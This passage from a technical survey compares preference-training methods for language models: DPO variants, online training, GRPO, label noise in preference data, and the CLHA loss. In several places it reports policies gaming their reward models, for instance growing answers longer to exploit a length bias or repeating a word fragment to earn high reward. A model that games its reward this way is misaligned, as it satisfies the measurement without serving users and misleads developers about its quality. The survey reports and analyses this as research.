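| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, weights copied every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two benchmarks measure accuracy on mathematics problems, and the other two use versions of GPT-4 to judge answers to open-ended prompts. Offline DPO beat the starting model on all four, but online DPO and GRPO did clearly better. Neither was consistently ahead, which suggests that training on fresh responses mattered more than the choice between a contrastive loss and a reinforcement learning loss.

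The responses did not have to be completely up to date. On mathematics, copying the weights to the generating model only once every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500, as good as fully online training, but training on the chat prompts was unstable at that interval. Less frequent copying saves time because the generating model can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues also found no benefit from adding an SFT term on the mathematics task. The chosen responses' likelihoods barely fell in their runs, so the term had little displacement to correct.

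Generating new responses during training brings back some of the drawbacks of RLHF. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it is slow and makes reward hacking more likely. The paper describes iterative training as a compromise, in which developers generate a batch of responses, train on it offline and repeat with the updated model.

Iterative DPO can improve results even without new human labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a reward model in place of human labellers so that they knew the true preferences. Offline DPO learned directly from the labelled pairs, while iterative DPO fitted a separate preference model to the same pairs and then used it to label the policy's new responses.

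Offline DPO had a win rate of 63.3%, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses. Iterative DPO's win rate was 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

The preference model can't contain more information about the labellers than the pairs used to train it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to how well the model uses that information. It started from the same checkpoint as the policy but was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of several new responses. Iterative DPO's advantage depends on how noisy the labels are. At a noise rate of 30%, its win rate was 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO. At 45%, its win rate fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO's was 37.6%. Each round trains the policy on labels from the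 preference model, so a poor preference model can do more damage with every round.

In the 2024 study, iterative DPO also did poorly on programming. It solved 3.2% of CodeContest problems, more than offline DPO but far fewer than the SFT model. The mathematics results from Lanchantin and colleagues show that DPO can work on tasks with checkable answers, but the two studies used different models, tasks and training schedules, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast.

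### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the largest controlled test of DPO variants among these studies. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. Because some of the 19 comparisons would probably look significant by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05.

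| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the experiment is too small to show that the variants make no difference. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With five runs per method, a variant whose accuracy varied as much would need a lead of about six points to be significantly better. A data-ordering bug also gave 12 of the 20 methods identical final losses in all five runs, so the runs may not have been independent. Li later fixed the bug and retrained the main methods three times each,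 and their ranking did not change.

SimPO's result may reflect its settings. Li set β to 0.1 and the target margin to 0.5. SimPO multiplies the difference in average log-likelihood by β, so to reach the margin, the chosen response's average log-likelihood per token would have to exceed the rejected response's by 5, making its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. The Tulu 3 developers tried SimPO with β at 2 and 10. ORPO's lead could come from SFT, which makes up most of its loss. SFT on the reference solutions reached 54.4% in Li's main comparison.

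The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, while DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. Much of the gap between SimPO and SFT came from formatting, because the scorer accepted only answers in the expected form. When Li scored the answers with a more flexible rule, SimPO's accuracy fell by 4.9 points and SFT's rose by 3.9, leaving them about 0.6 points apart.

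Li's comparison with online reinforcement learning gave equally uneven results. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, nine points above DPO. On MATH, a harder benchmark not used in training, the two were less than 0.1 points apart. At half a billion parameters, GRPO scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K and cost 46 times as much as the offline methods. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models, where the offline rankings changed most.

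Tuning a loss can affect results more than the choice of loss. In the Tulu 3 developers' early tests on UltraFeedback, length-normalised DPO had average scores between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Plain DPO scored 55.2, PPO scored 55.5 with its better setting, and the model before preference training scored 55.7. A comparison that tries only one setting per method could therefore produce almost any ranking of these methods.

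### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

Developers can also use both methods in sequence. Tulu 3 went through SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then PPO on tasks with checkable answers. In the last stage, a program gave the policy a fixed reward if its answer was correct or followed the instruction exactly, and no reward otherwise. The scoring didn't use a learned reward model, so errors in such a model couldn't distort the reward. When the developers added a reward model's scores to the program's reward, the results became noisier.

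| Benchmark (8-billion-parameter model) | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved the three skills it targeted but barely changed the overall average, which rose by 0.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The final DPO run for the smaller model took 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the reinforcement learning run took 65 hours on the same number.

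The DPO stage still helped prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Starting from the SFT model instead gave the same reward on the training problems, but the policy had to move further from its starting point. The developers found that starting from a stronger model usually gave better results on the test problems as well.

### How scoring can mislead

Most tests of chat models use another language model as the judge, and a high win rate can hide a loss of other abilities. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 27.3% to 83.1% but lowered its accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

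Judge models also tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore offers a length-controlled win rate. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and then estimates how often a system would win if both answers were equally long. Zhang and colleagues report both figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
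|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| IPO | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DP3O (their own method) | 15.3% | 19.3% |

Correcting for length widens DPO's lead over SLiC-HF from 1.8 to 5.9 points and reverses the order of DPO and DP3O. The correction doesn't address other biases a judge may have, such as a bias toward a particular style.

Reward models can share this bias and pass it on during training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses to chat prompts grew longer in their online runs, and they suspect that the policy was exploiting their reward model's bias toward length. They kept the reward model but divided its scores by length when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate.

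Another problem is that the SLiC-HF and RRHF experiments used the same reward model for training and evaluation. Spangher and colleagues trained their policies with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated them with reward models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. On TL;DR, the win rates under the smaller evaluator were 66% for IPO, 65% for GRPO and 62% for DPO. Under the larger one, they were 75% for GRPO and 69% for both IPO and DPO. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about three points, so chance could explain some of the change in order.

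The smaller reward model gave lower win rates in this case, so reusing a reward model doesn't always inflate the results. Spangher and colleagues also saw policies earn high rewards while producing the same output again and again. One of their sample summaries is a single word fragment repeated dozens of times.

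## Kinds of noise in preference data and the harm they do

Researchers use "noise" for several faults in preference data. In a flipped pair, the label marks the worse response as chosen. In a near-tie, the responses are so similar in quality that the label means little. In a low-quality pair, even the chosen response is poor, whether or not the label is right.

### Flipped pairs, near-ties and low-quality pairs

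Suppose the prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Effect of a contrastive loss | Effect of an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pair | "90" | "100" | Favours the wrong answer over the right one | Makes the wrong answer more likely |
| Near-tie | "100" | "It boils at 100" | Favours short answers, or whatever else separates the two | Makes a good answer more likely |
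| Low-quality pair | "90" | "50" | Favours the smaller error | Makes the wrong answer more likely |

Pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality do little harm if their labels are random, since some annotators will choose the longer answer and others the shorter, and the resulting updates roughly cancel out. If most annotators share a preference, such as for longer answers, the updates add up and the policy learns that preference.

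The low-quality pair has a correct label, so even a dataset with a noise rate of zero can contain many pairs like it.

People disagree more often about responses that are close in quality. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared individual ratings of text and speech with those of a full panel. One person's rating matched the panel's choice for 76–78% of the prompts where AI ratings of the responses were furthest apart, but for only 49–52% where they were closest. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related test on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also state how strongly they prefer a response. The stated strength helped predict whether another annotator would agree, although it could not be read as a probability.

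### When annotators have different values

Some disagreements arise because annotators have different priorities, even when no one has made a mistake and the choice isn't close. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The best reply depends on whether an annotator cares most about medical accuracy, sending the user to a doctor, or avoiding needless worry.

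Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs from two safety datasets against 21 principles, one at a time, to measure how often the principles conflict. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least one principle favoured one response and at least one favoured the other. Relabelling can't settle these pairs because a new label only replaces one person's priorities with another's, so a developer has to decide whose priorities the model should follow.

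Groups of annotators can also differ systematically. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On those pairs, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random mistakes could cause some of these reversals, but only if both annotators in a group made the same mistake on the same pair.

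On a looser measure, Jha also found that the groups disagreed about as often when the models that wrote the responses were closely matched (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). Near-ties could still be a cause, because a strong model and a weak one can write equally good answers to an easy prompt.

### Measured noise rates

A common estimate is that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. It comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected rates from earlier studies. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The table shows what counts as the correct label for each figure.

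| Labels tested | Taken as the truth | Data | Disagreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Other people's judgements | MT-Bench | 19–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges | Human labels | Five datasets | 15–41% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models | Human labels | Four datasets | 21–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| Human | Another annotator | Helpful and Harmless | About 37% | Galatolo and Beloucif |
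| One expert | Another expert | MultiPref | 50.1% | Jha |
| Human | Agreement among principles | Helpful and Harmless (harmlessness part) | 28.9% | Buyl and colleagues |
| Human | Agreement among principles | PKU-SafeRLHF | 14.4% | Buyl and colleagues |
| Reward models | Agreement among principles | The same two datasets | 21–23% and 13–18% | Buyl and colleagues |

Some of these comparisons test human labels for errors, while others assume the human labels are correct. In the second kind, if 25% of the human labels were wrong, a perfect AI judge would appear to have a noise rate of 25%.

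Buyl and colleagues avoid that problem by using principles instead of people. They count a label as arbitrary if at least one principle favours the other response and none favours the chosen one. But GPT-4o applied the principles, so this standard depends on its judgement. When GPT-4o also annotated the harmlessness data, it contradicted the principles less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Its rate was low mostly because its labels were compared with its own application of the principles.

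AI judges can also be inconsistent, which a developer can measure without an outside standard. Jha had three open-weight models compare the same responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed their verdicts on 23.7% to 44.6% of items.

On the pairs where each of Jha's groups was unanimous, leaving out ties lowers the disagreement from 23.6% to 9.2%. The 20–40% range is therefore how often two sources of labels disagree. The share of plain mistakes is probably lower, since near-ties and differences in values also cause disagreement.

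### Injecting noise at known rates

An experimenter who adds the noise deliberately can control the standard of truth. Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as correct. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt from T5-Large, a fine-tuned language model with 770 million parameters, and grouped them into four random pairs. They labelled the pairs with three kinds of noise:

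| Noise | How it produces a label | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Flips the correct label with a fixed probability | Careless mistakes |
| Stochastic | Draws the label from a Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs flip more often | Uncertain human judgement |
| Gaussian | Adds random error to both scores, then picks the higher one | An inaccurate reward model |

The researchers adjusted each kind of noise to produce rates from 5% to 50% and trained T5-Large with DPO on the resulting labels. The tasks were TL;DR summarisation and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. They used the gold reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the SFT model, and repeated each experiment 5–10 times.

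Raising the noise rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but it made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

Counting labels helps explain the steep fall. Among 100 similar pairs, a noise rate of 30% leaves 70 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, a lead of 40. Extra noise mostly reduces this comfortable majority until the rate reaches 45%, where the lead is only 10, about the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation.

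A later experiment with a newer model gave a similar result at the lower noise rates. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, randomly flipped labels in a set of about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on them with DPO. Its win rate against the same model trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

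Gao and colleagues' settings also help to interpret the measured noise rates. On TL;DR, stochastic noise reached 20% at a temperature of 0.9 and 25% at 1.25. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has a temperature of 1, so annotators who followed it exactly would disagree with the gold model on about 21% of pairs on TL;DR and about 29% on the dialogue task. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports 33.6% for its simulated Bradley-Terry labels. If the gold model's scores are on a realistic scale, RLHF's usual model of human choice therefore predicts disagreement of roughly 20–30%, even without careless mistakes.

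Gao and colleagues tried two standard ways to limit overfitting. Raising β, which strengthens the KL regularisation, did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes lowered the win rate. Raising the dropout rate lowered the win rate substantially. Both methods limit learning from correct and flipped labels alike, whereas confidence-based filtering is meant to separate them.

At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that only the rate matters. But in all three, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one for every pair when the rate is below 50%, which may not be true of real noise. For example, a real reward model can consistently overrate long answers, while the Gaussian errors had no systematic bias.

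### A guarantee for well-separated data

Im and Li studied the same question mathematically for DPO, IPO and the version of SLiC that measures likelihoods against a reference model. Their set-up has two types of prompt and two possible one-token responses, with a different response being better for each type.

The guarantee requires the model's final embeddings to cluster around a separate direction for each of the two types of prompt, with the two directions far enough apart. Training must also stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Under these conditions, the error rate on new pairs very probably stays close to zero until the noise rate nears 50%. With a larger dataset or tighter clusters, the noise rate can come closer to 50% before the error rate rises.

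When the clusters are diffuse or close together, the model needs many more examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. Going from 20% to 40% noise multiplies this factor by nine. The results are almost the same for random flips and for labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two.

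Im and Li tested the theory on statements that express or reject an attitude, using Llama 3.1 8B. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate. The pattern was similar for all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two kinds more widely and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated less noise.

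Ordinary preference training can fall outside these conditions. Real responses contain many tokens, and developers may train for long enough that flipped pairs gain weight relative to correct ones. The guarantee also covers only the sign of the implicit reward margin, so a policy can rank pairs correctly and still write poor answers.

### DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on the same noisy labels

Galatolo and Beloucif compared the losses on labels from an imperfect classifier. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 labelled pairs, and had it label up to 50,000 more. On the Helpful and Harmless data, its labels matched the original ones 57–62% of the time, so its noise rate was about 40% if the original labels are correct.

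With DPO, the 50,000 classifier labels were about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original ones. Im and Li's formula gives a similar estimate: at noise rates of 38–43%, 50,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,000 to 2,900 clean ones. The match may be partly luck, because the classifier's errors are not random and the original labels contain noise too.

To compare the losses, Galatolo and Beloucif trained five models on three datasets. For each loss, they compared a model trained on the classifier's labels with one trained on the original labels and one trained on random labels. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged the answers. Counting which model won more comparisons, with ties left out, gives these totals:

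| Loss | Classifier labels beat original labels | Classifier labels beat random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO is the most robust to noise and DPO the least, but the comparison with random labels undermines the claim about IPO. In 12 of the 15 cases, IPO produced a better model from random labels than from the classifier's partly correct ones. If IPO doesn't benefit from better labels, noise will not appear to hurt it. IPO may have been badly tuned for these runs, or it may have made the models worse whenever the labels were consistent enough to learn from.

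The evidence against DPO is also mixed. On the Helpful and Harmless data, DPO models trained on the classifier's labels lost 61–67% of comparisons with those trained on the original labels, usually a larger share than for CPO or KTO. On UltraFeedback, however, the share was larger for KTO than for DPO with all five models. This is surprising, since KTO's loss function should limit the effect of many wrong labels.

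Each comparison also uses only one loss. A loss that benefits greatly from good labels can suffer more when they get worse and still produce the best model on noisy data. The experiment doesn't reliably rank the four losses.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels. If the flips are random, about 90% of the labels on every kind of prompt are still correct. If the flips are all on the 100 pairs with the longest responses, every label on those pairs is wrong, and the policy can learn a consistent but false rule about long responses.

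Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated such flips in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable they were to the model, and the size of the implicit reward margin, then flipped the pairs with the highest probabilities. The table shows how a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model performed after DPO, with the win rate measured against the SFT model. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data with a large gap between chosen and rejected responses.

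| Flipped pairs | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, ranking accuracy | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the pairs lowered the win rate by 53 points, although the policy still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly. SimPO's win rate also fell, from 65.1% to 30.0%. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate recovered at the higher noise rates even as its ranking accuracy approached chance. Ranking accuracy, which Im and Li's theory covers, is therefore a poor measure of answer quality.

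The harm also varied between models. With 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs flipped, DPO gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 62.9% but left Mistral 7B at 45.8%, worse than before training. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, DPO still helped at 45% noise. But Xu and colleagues' main experiments had no matching runs with random flips, so the pattern of the flips may not explain the contrast. The wide gap between chosen and rejected responses in HH_Golden could also make each flipped pair more damaging.

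Luo and colleagues directly compared random and feature-dependent label flips in a simulation where a simple linear model had to recover a known direction of preference from labelled pairs. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's estimate was about 22 degrees from the true direction when the flips were random and about 34 degrees from it when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the error was about 9 degrees in both set-ups, so the pattern of the flips accounts for nearly all of the difference.

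The kind of noise therefore matters, at least in this simulation. Random flips and Bradley-Terry noise do similar harm at the same rate because they leave most labels on similar prompts correct. Flips that follow a pattern can make most labels wrong for some kinds of prompt, and more data with the same pattern won't correct that. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold at the average flip rate when some labels are more likely to flip than others, but they expect a higher error if an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Their argument for the average rate relies on the number of flipped labels, which may not be enough when the flips cluster.

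There is less evidence on the other kinds of noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026) replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties. At 30%, a loss that treats ties separately scored 68.5, compared with 51.6 for RE-PO, a rival method. This suggests that ties need their own treatment, but it doesn't show whether a tie does more or less harm than a flip. None of these experiments injected low-quality pairs. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that the best loss depends on whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own.

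Flips on near-ties are also the hardest to find. Luo and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error rate for a test that uses one label to decide whether a pair is flipped, assuming flipped and correct labels are equally common. Even a test given the true margin between the responses is wrong 5% of the time at a margin of 3, 27% at 1 and 50% at zero.

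## CLHA: rescoring inside the training loss

CLHA, short for Contrastive Learning Framework for Human Alignment, uses a reward model's scores to decide how each preference pair enters the loss. It combines a hinge loss like RRHF's with the SFT term from PRO and adds two rules. If two responses have nearly equal scores, CLHA leaves the pair out of the contrastive loss. If the chosen response scores below zero, CLHA drops the SFT term for that example. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that CLHA achieved higher rewards than PRO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but their experiments don't make clear what caused the gain.

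### One training step

Each training example has a prompt and a list of l responses, ranked from best to worst. On the original Helpful and Harmless data, l is 2 and the ranking is the human label. A reward model gives the response ranked i a score r_i, and the policy gives it a length-normalised log-likelihood p_i. The loss is

loss = Σ k_ij · max(0, p_j − p_i + (j − i) · λ) − g · 0.05 · (l − 1)² · log π(y_1 | x)

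The sum covers every pair in which response i ranks above response j. The switch k_ij is 0 if the two scores are nearly equal and 1 otherwise. The switch g is 0 if the top response scores below zero and 1 otherwise. The target margin is λ times the difference in rank between the two responses.

Suppose a list has three responses, λ is 0.1, and scores within 0.5 of each other count as nearly equal. These settings are illustrative because Fang and colleagues don't report theirs.

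| Rank | Reward score | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The policy currently favours the second response over the first, so that pair has a hinge loss of −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. CLHA drops the pair because the two responses' scores differ by only 0.1. The first response leads the third by 0.1, short of the target margin of 0.2, so that loss is 0.1. The second response leads the third by 0.3, more than its target of 0.1, so that loss is zero. If CLHA had kept the first pair, that pair would have contributed three quarters of the contrastive loss.

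The top response scores above zero, so the loss includes the SFT term with a weight of 0.05 · 2² = 0.2. If the SFT loss is averaged over tokens, the term adds 0.2 · 1.2 = 0.24, for a total of 0.34.

The SFT weight is 0.05 for a pair, 0.2 for three responses and 0.45 for four. It grows roughly in step with the number of pairs in the contrastive part, which is one, three and six. As with DPO, the balance within an example depends much more on whether the implementation averages or sums the SFT loss. For a 40-token chosen response in an ordinary pair, the SFT term's push is 0.05 if averaged and 2 if summed, compared with 1 from an active hinge loss.

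The reward model and the responses stay fixed during training, so both switches have the same value each time an example comes up. A developer could get the same result by computing them once in advance and preparing two datasets, one for the contrastive loss and one for the SFT term. Only the hinge loss changes as the policy learns.

### A sign error in the published equations

Equations 4 and 5 in *CLHA*, which define the contrastive loss, have the two likelihoods the wrong way round. As printed, the loss rises when the preferred response becomes more likely. The formula above reverses the sign.

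In the running example from earlier sections, the chosen response has an average log-likelihood of −1.0 and the rejected one −1.2. With λ at 0.1, the corrected loss is max(0, −1.2 + 1.0 + 0.1) = 0, because the chosen response already leads by 0.2, which is more than λ. The printed version gives max(0, −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, and training would reduce this loss by making the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely.

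This is probably a misprint. Fang and colleagues' contrastive loss improved the reward by more than two points, which is hard to explain if it favored the worse response. Still, anyone who implements the method from the equations alone would train the policy to prefer the worse response.

### What the two switches do to noisy pairs

The switches handle some kinds of noise better than others. The next table uses invented scores and the same threshold of 0.5.

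| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Contrastive loss | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, good answer | 2.0 | −1.0 | On | On |
| Near-tie between good answers | 2.0 | 1.9 | Off | On |
| Low-quality pair | −1.0 | −3.0 | On | Off |
| Flipped pair, bad answer marked as chosen | −1.0 | 2.0 | On | Off |
| Flipped pair, both answers good | 1.0 | 3.0 | On | On |

CLHA handles near-ties and low-quality pairs sensibly if the scores are accurate. When both answers are good, the policy still learns to imitate one of them, but it doesn't learn an arbitrary preference between them. If both are bad, it learns which is worse without learning to imitate the better one.

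CLHA handles flipped pairs poorly. Its test for nearly equal scores doesn't remove a pair whose scores clearly contradict the label, since those scores are far apart. In both flipped rows, the contrastive loss therefore pushes the policy towards the worse answer until that answer leads by the full margin. The SFT switch limits the damage only if the worse answer scores below zero. PRO's temperature instead reverses the direction of training on these pairs, because their reward gap is negative.

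The near-tie rule can also discard useful labels. Suppose two fluent answers differ in one fact, and a human annotator notices the error. A small reward model without the relevant knowledge may score the answers almost equally. CLHA then drops the pair from the contrastive loss, even though the human label contains information that the reward model lacks.

Fang and colleagues don't report what share of the pairs or SFT terms their rules removed, so we don't know how often any of this happens.

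### The omelette and the home address

Fang and colleagues illustrate the method with two pairs from the data. In the pair about an omelette, the chosen response scores −0.081 and the rejected one −1.112. In the pair about a home address, the scores are 4.581 and −0.162.

| | Omelette | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | −0.081 | 4.581 |
| Score of the rejected response | −1.112 | −0.162 |
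| Gap | 1.031 | 4.743 |
| Probability that the chosen response is better, under Bradley-Terry | 74% | 99% |
| SFT term | Off | On |

In the easy case, the home-address pair, the reward model gives the chosen response a high score, well above the rejected response's, so both parts of the loss apply.

The omelette pair loses its SFT term, although here too the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The label's order may well be right, and the pair stays in the contrastive loss unless the threshold for nearly equal scores is larger than its gap of 1.031. CLHA therefore trains the model to rank the preferred answer above the alternative but not to imitate it. That could be reasonable for a mediocre recipe, but the answer's score is only 0.081 below the cutoff.

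The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, though. Adding 0.1 to every score would raise the omelette answer's score to 0.019 and turn on its SFT term at full weight, without changing the gap of 1.031. The home-address answer would lose its SFT term only if every score fell by more than 4.581.

### Where the zero cutoff falls

A cutoff at zero could still work if zero happened to separate good answers from bad ones on this data. The PRO experiments give some idea of where it falls, because Song and colleagues passed their evaluation scores through a sigmoid and reported them on a scale from 0 to 100. A raw score of zero becomes 50. They used the same two reward models as Fang and colleagues, one for training and a larger one for evaluation, and reported results for each part of the dataset:

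| Part of the dataset | Training pairs | SFT model | PRO | PRO without its SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 42,537 | 55.96 | 62.96 | 67.20 |
| Helpful, base | 43,835 | 41.36 | 48.51 | 46.60 |
| Helpful, rejection | 52,421 | 47.08 | 53.28 | 48.84 |
| Helpful, online | 22,007 | 54.08 | 59.02 | 49.33 |

The SFT model learned to imitate the chosen responses, so its scores are a rough guide to theirs. Its overall average was 48.83, which puts a raw score of zero close to the middle of the range. If the training reward model behaves similarly, the cutoff could remove the SFT term from a large share of the examples.

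It would also remove more of them from some parts of the data than from others. The SFT model's average score was about 56 on harmlessness prompts and 41 on the base helpfulness prompts. Part of that difference may be real, since a polite refusal is easier to write than a useful answer. But training a reward model on comparisons within prompts does not ensure that scores for different kinds of prompt are on the same scale, which a single cutoff requires.

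The last two columns suggest that the cutoff may even be counterproductive. Removing PRO's SFT term raised the reward on harmlessness prompts by more than four points and lowered it on all three helpfulness parts. A cutoff at zero would probably keep the term most often on the harmlessness pairs, where imitation seems to help least. The evidence is ambiguous, because removing the term also moved PRO's answers to harmlessness prompts much further from the human-chosen text, and some of the extra reward may come from exploiting the reward model.

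Comparing the chosen response with the policy's own answer to the same prompt would make more sense. Any constant the reward model adds for that prompt would cancel, and the SFT term would stay on only when the chosen response was better than the policy's answer. The APO losses are based on this distinction. The comparison would require generating one answer per prompt before training, and more if developers wanted to update it as the policy improved.

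### Rewards on the Helpful and Harmless data

Fang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and scored its answers with the evaluation reward model. The DPO figures in this table come from Song and colleagues because the CLHA experiments didn't include DPO.

| Method | Human pairs only | With an added ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.83 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 58.65 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 64.10 |
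| RRHF | 52.25 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 67.97 |
| CLHA | 57.72 | 68.30 |

CLHA leads PRO by 2.37 points on the human pairs. Assuming Fang and colleagues used the same 8,552 test prompts as Song and colleagues, chance in the choice of prompts can't easily explain this lead, because the standard error of the difference would be less than 0.8 points even if every answer scored either 0 or 100.

Fang and colleagues report no variation across training runs, so a lucky run could also account for some of the lead. The baseline figures match the PRO results to the second decimal place, which suggests that Fang and colleagues copied them instead of retraining the models. If so, small differences in code or settings could contribute to the lead.

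The lead is modest in practice. If all answers had about the same raw score, moving from 55.35 to 57.72 would be a gain of about 0.1 points on the reward model's raw scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 0.1 points higher than another wins 52% of comparisons. Real scores vary, which lowers the sigmoid's average slope, so the raw gain is probably somewhat larger.

With the ChatGPT responses, the lead shrinks to 0.33 points, small enough to be chance. Song and colleagues' version of PRO without the temperature scored 68.40 on the same data, slightly above CLHA. ChatGPT scored 68.48, so all three methods nearly matched the model they were imitating, which leaves little room for a better loss to show an advantage.

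CLHA's rules also have less effect on that data. Song and colleagues used the training reward model to sort each list of three responses, so the ranking already agrees with the scores. The top response is often ChatGPT's and usually has a high score, so the SFT term should rarely switch off. The larger gain on human pairs could mean that the reward model corrects errors in the human labels, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that CLHA brings the policy closer to the reward model's preferences.

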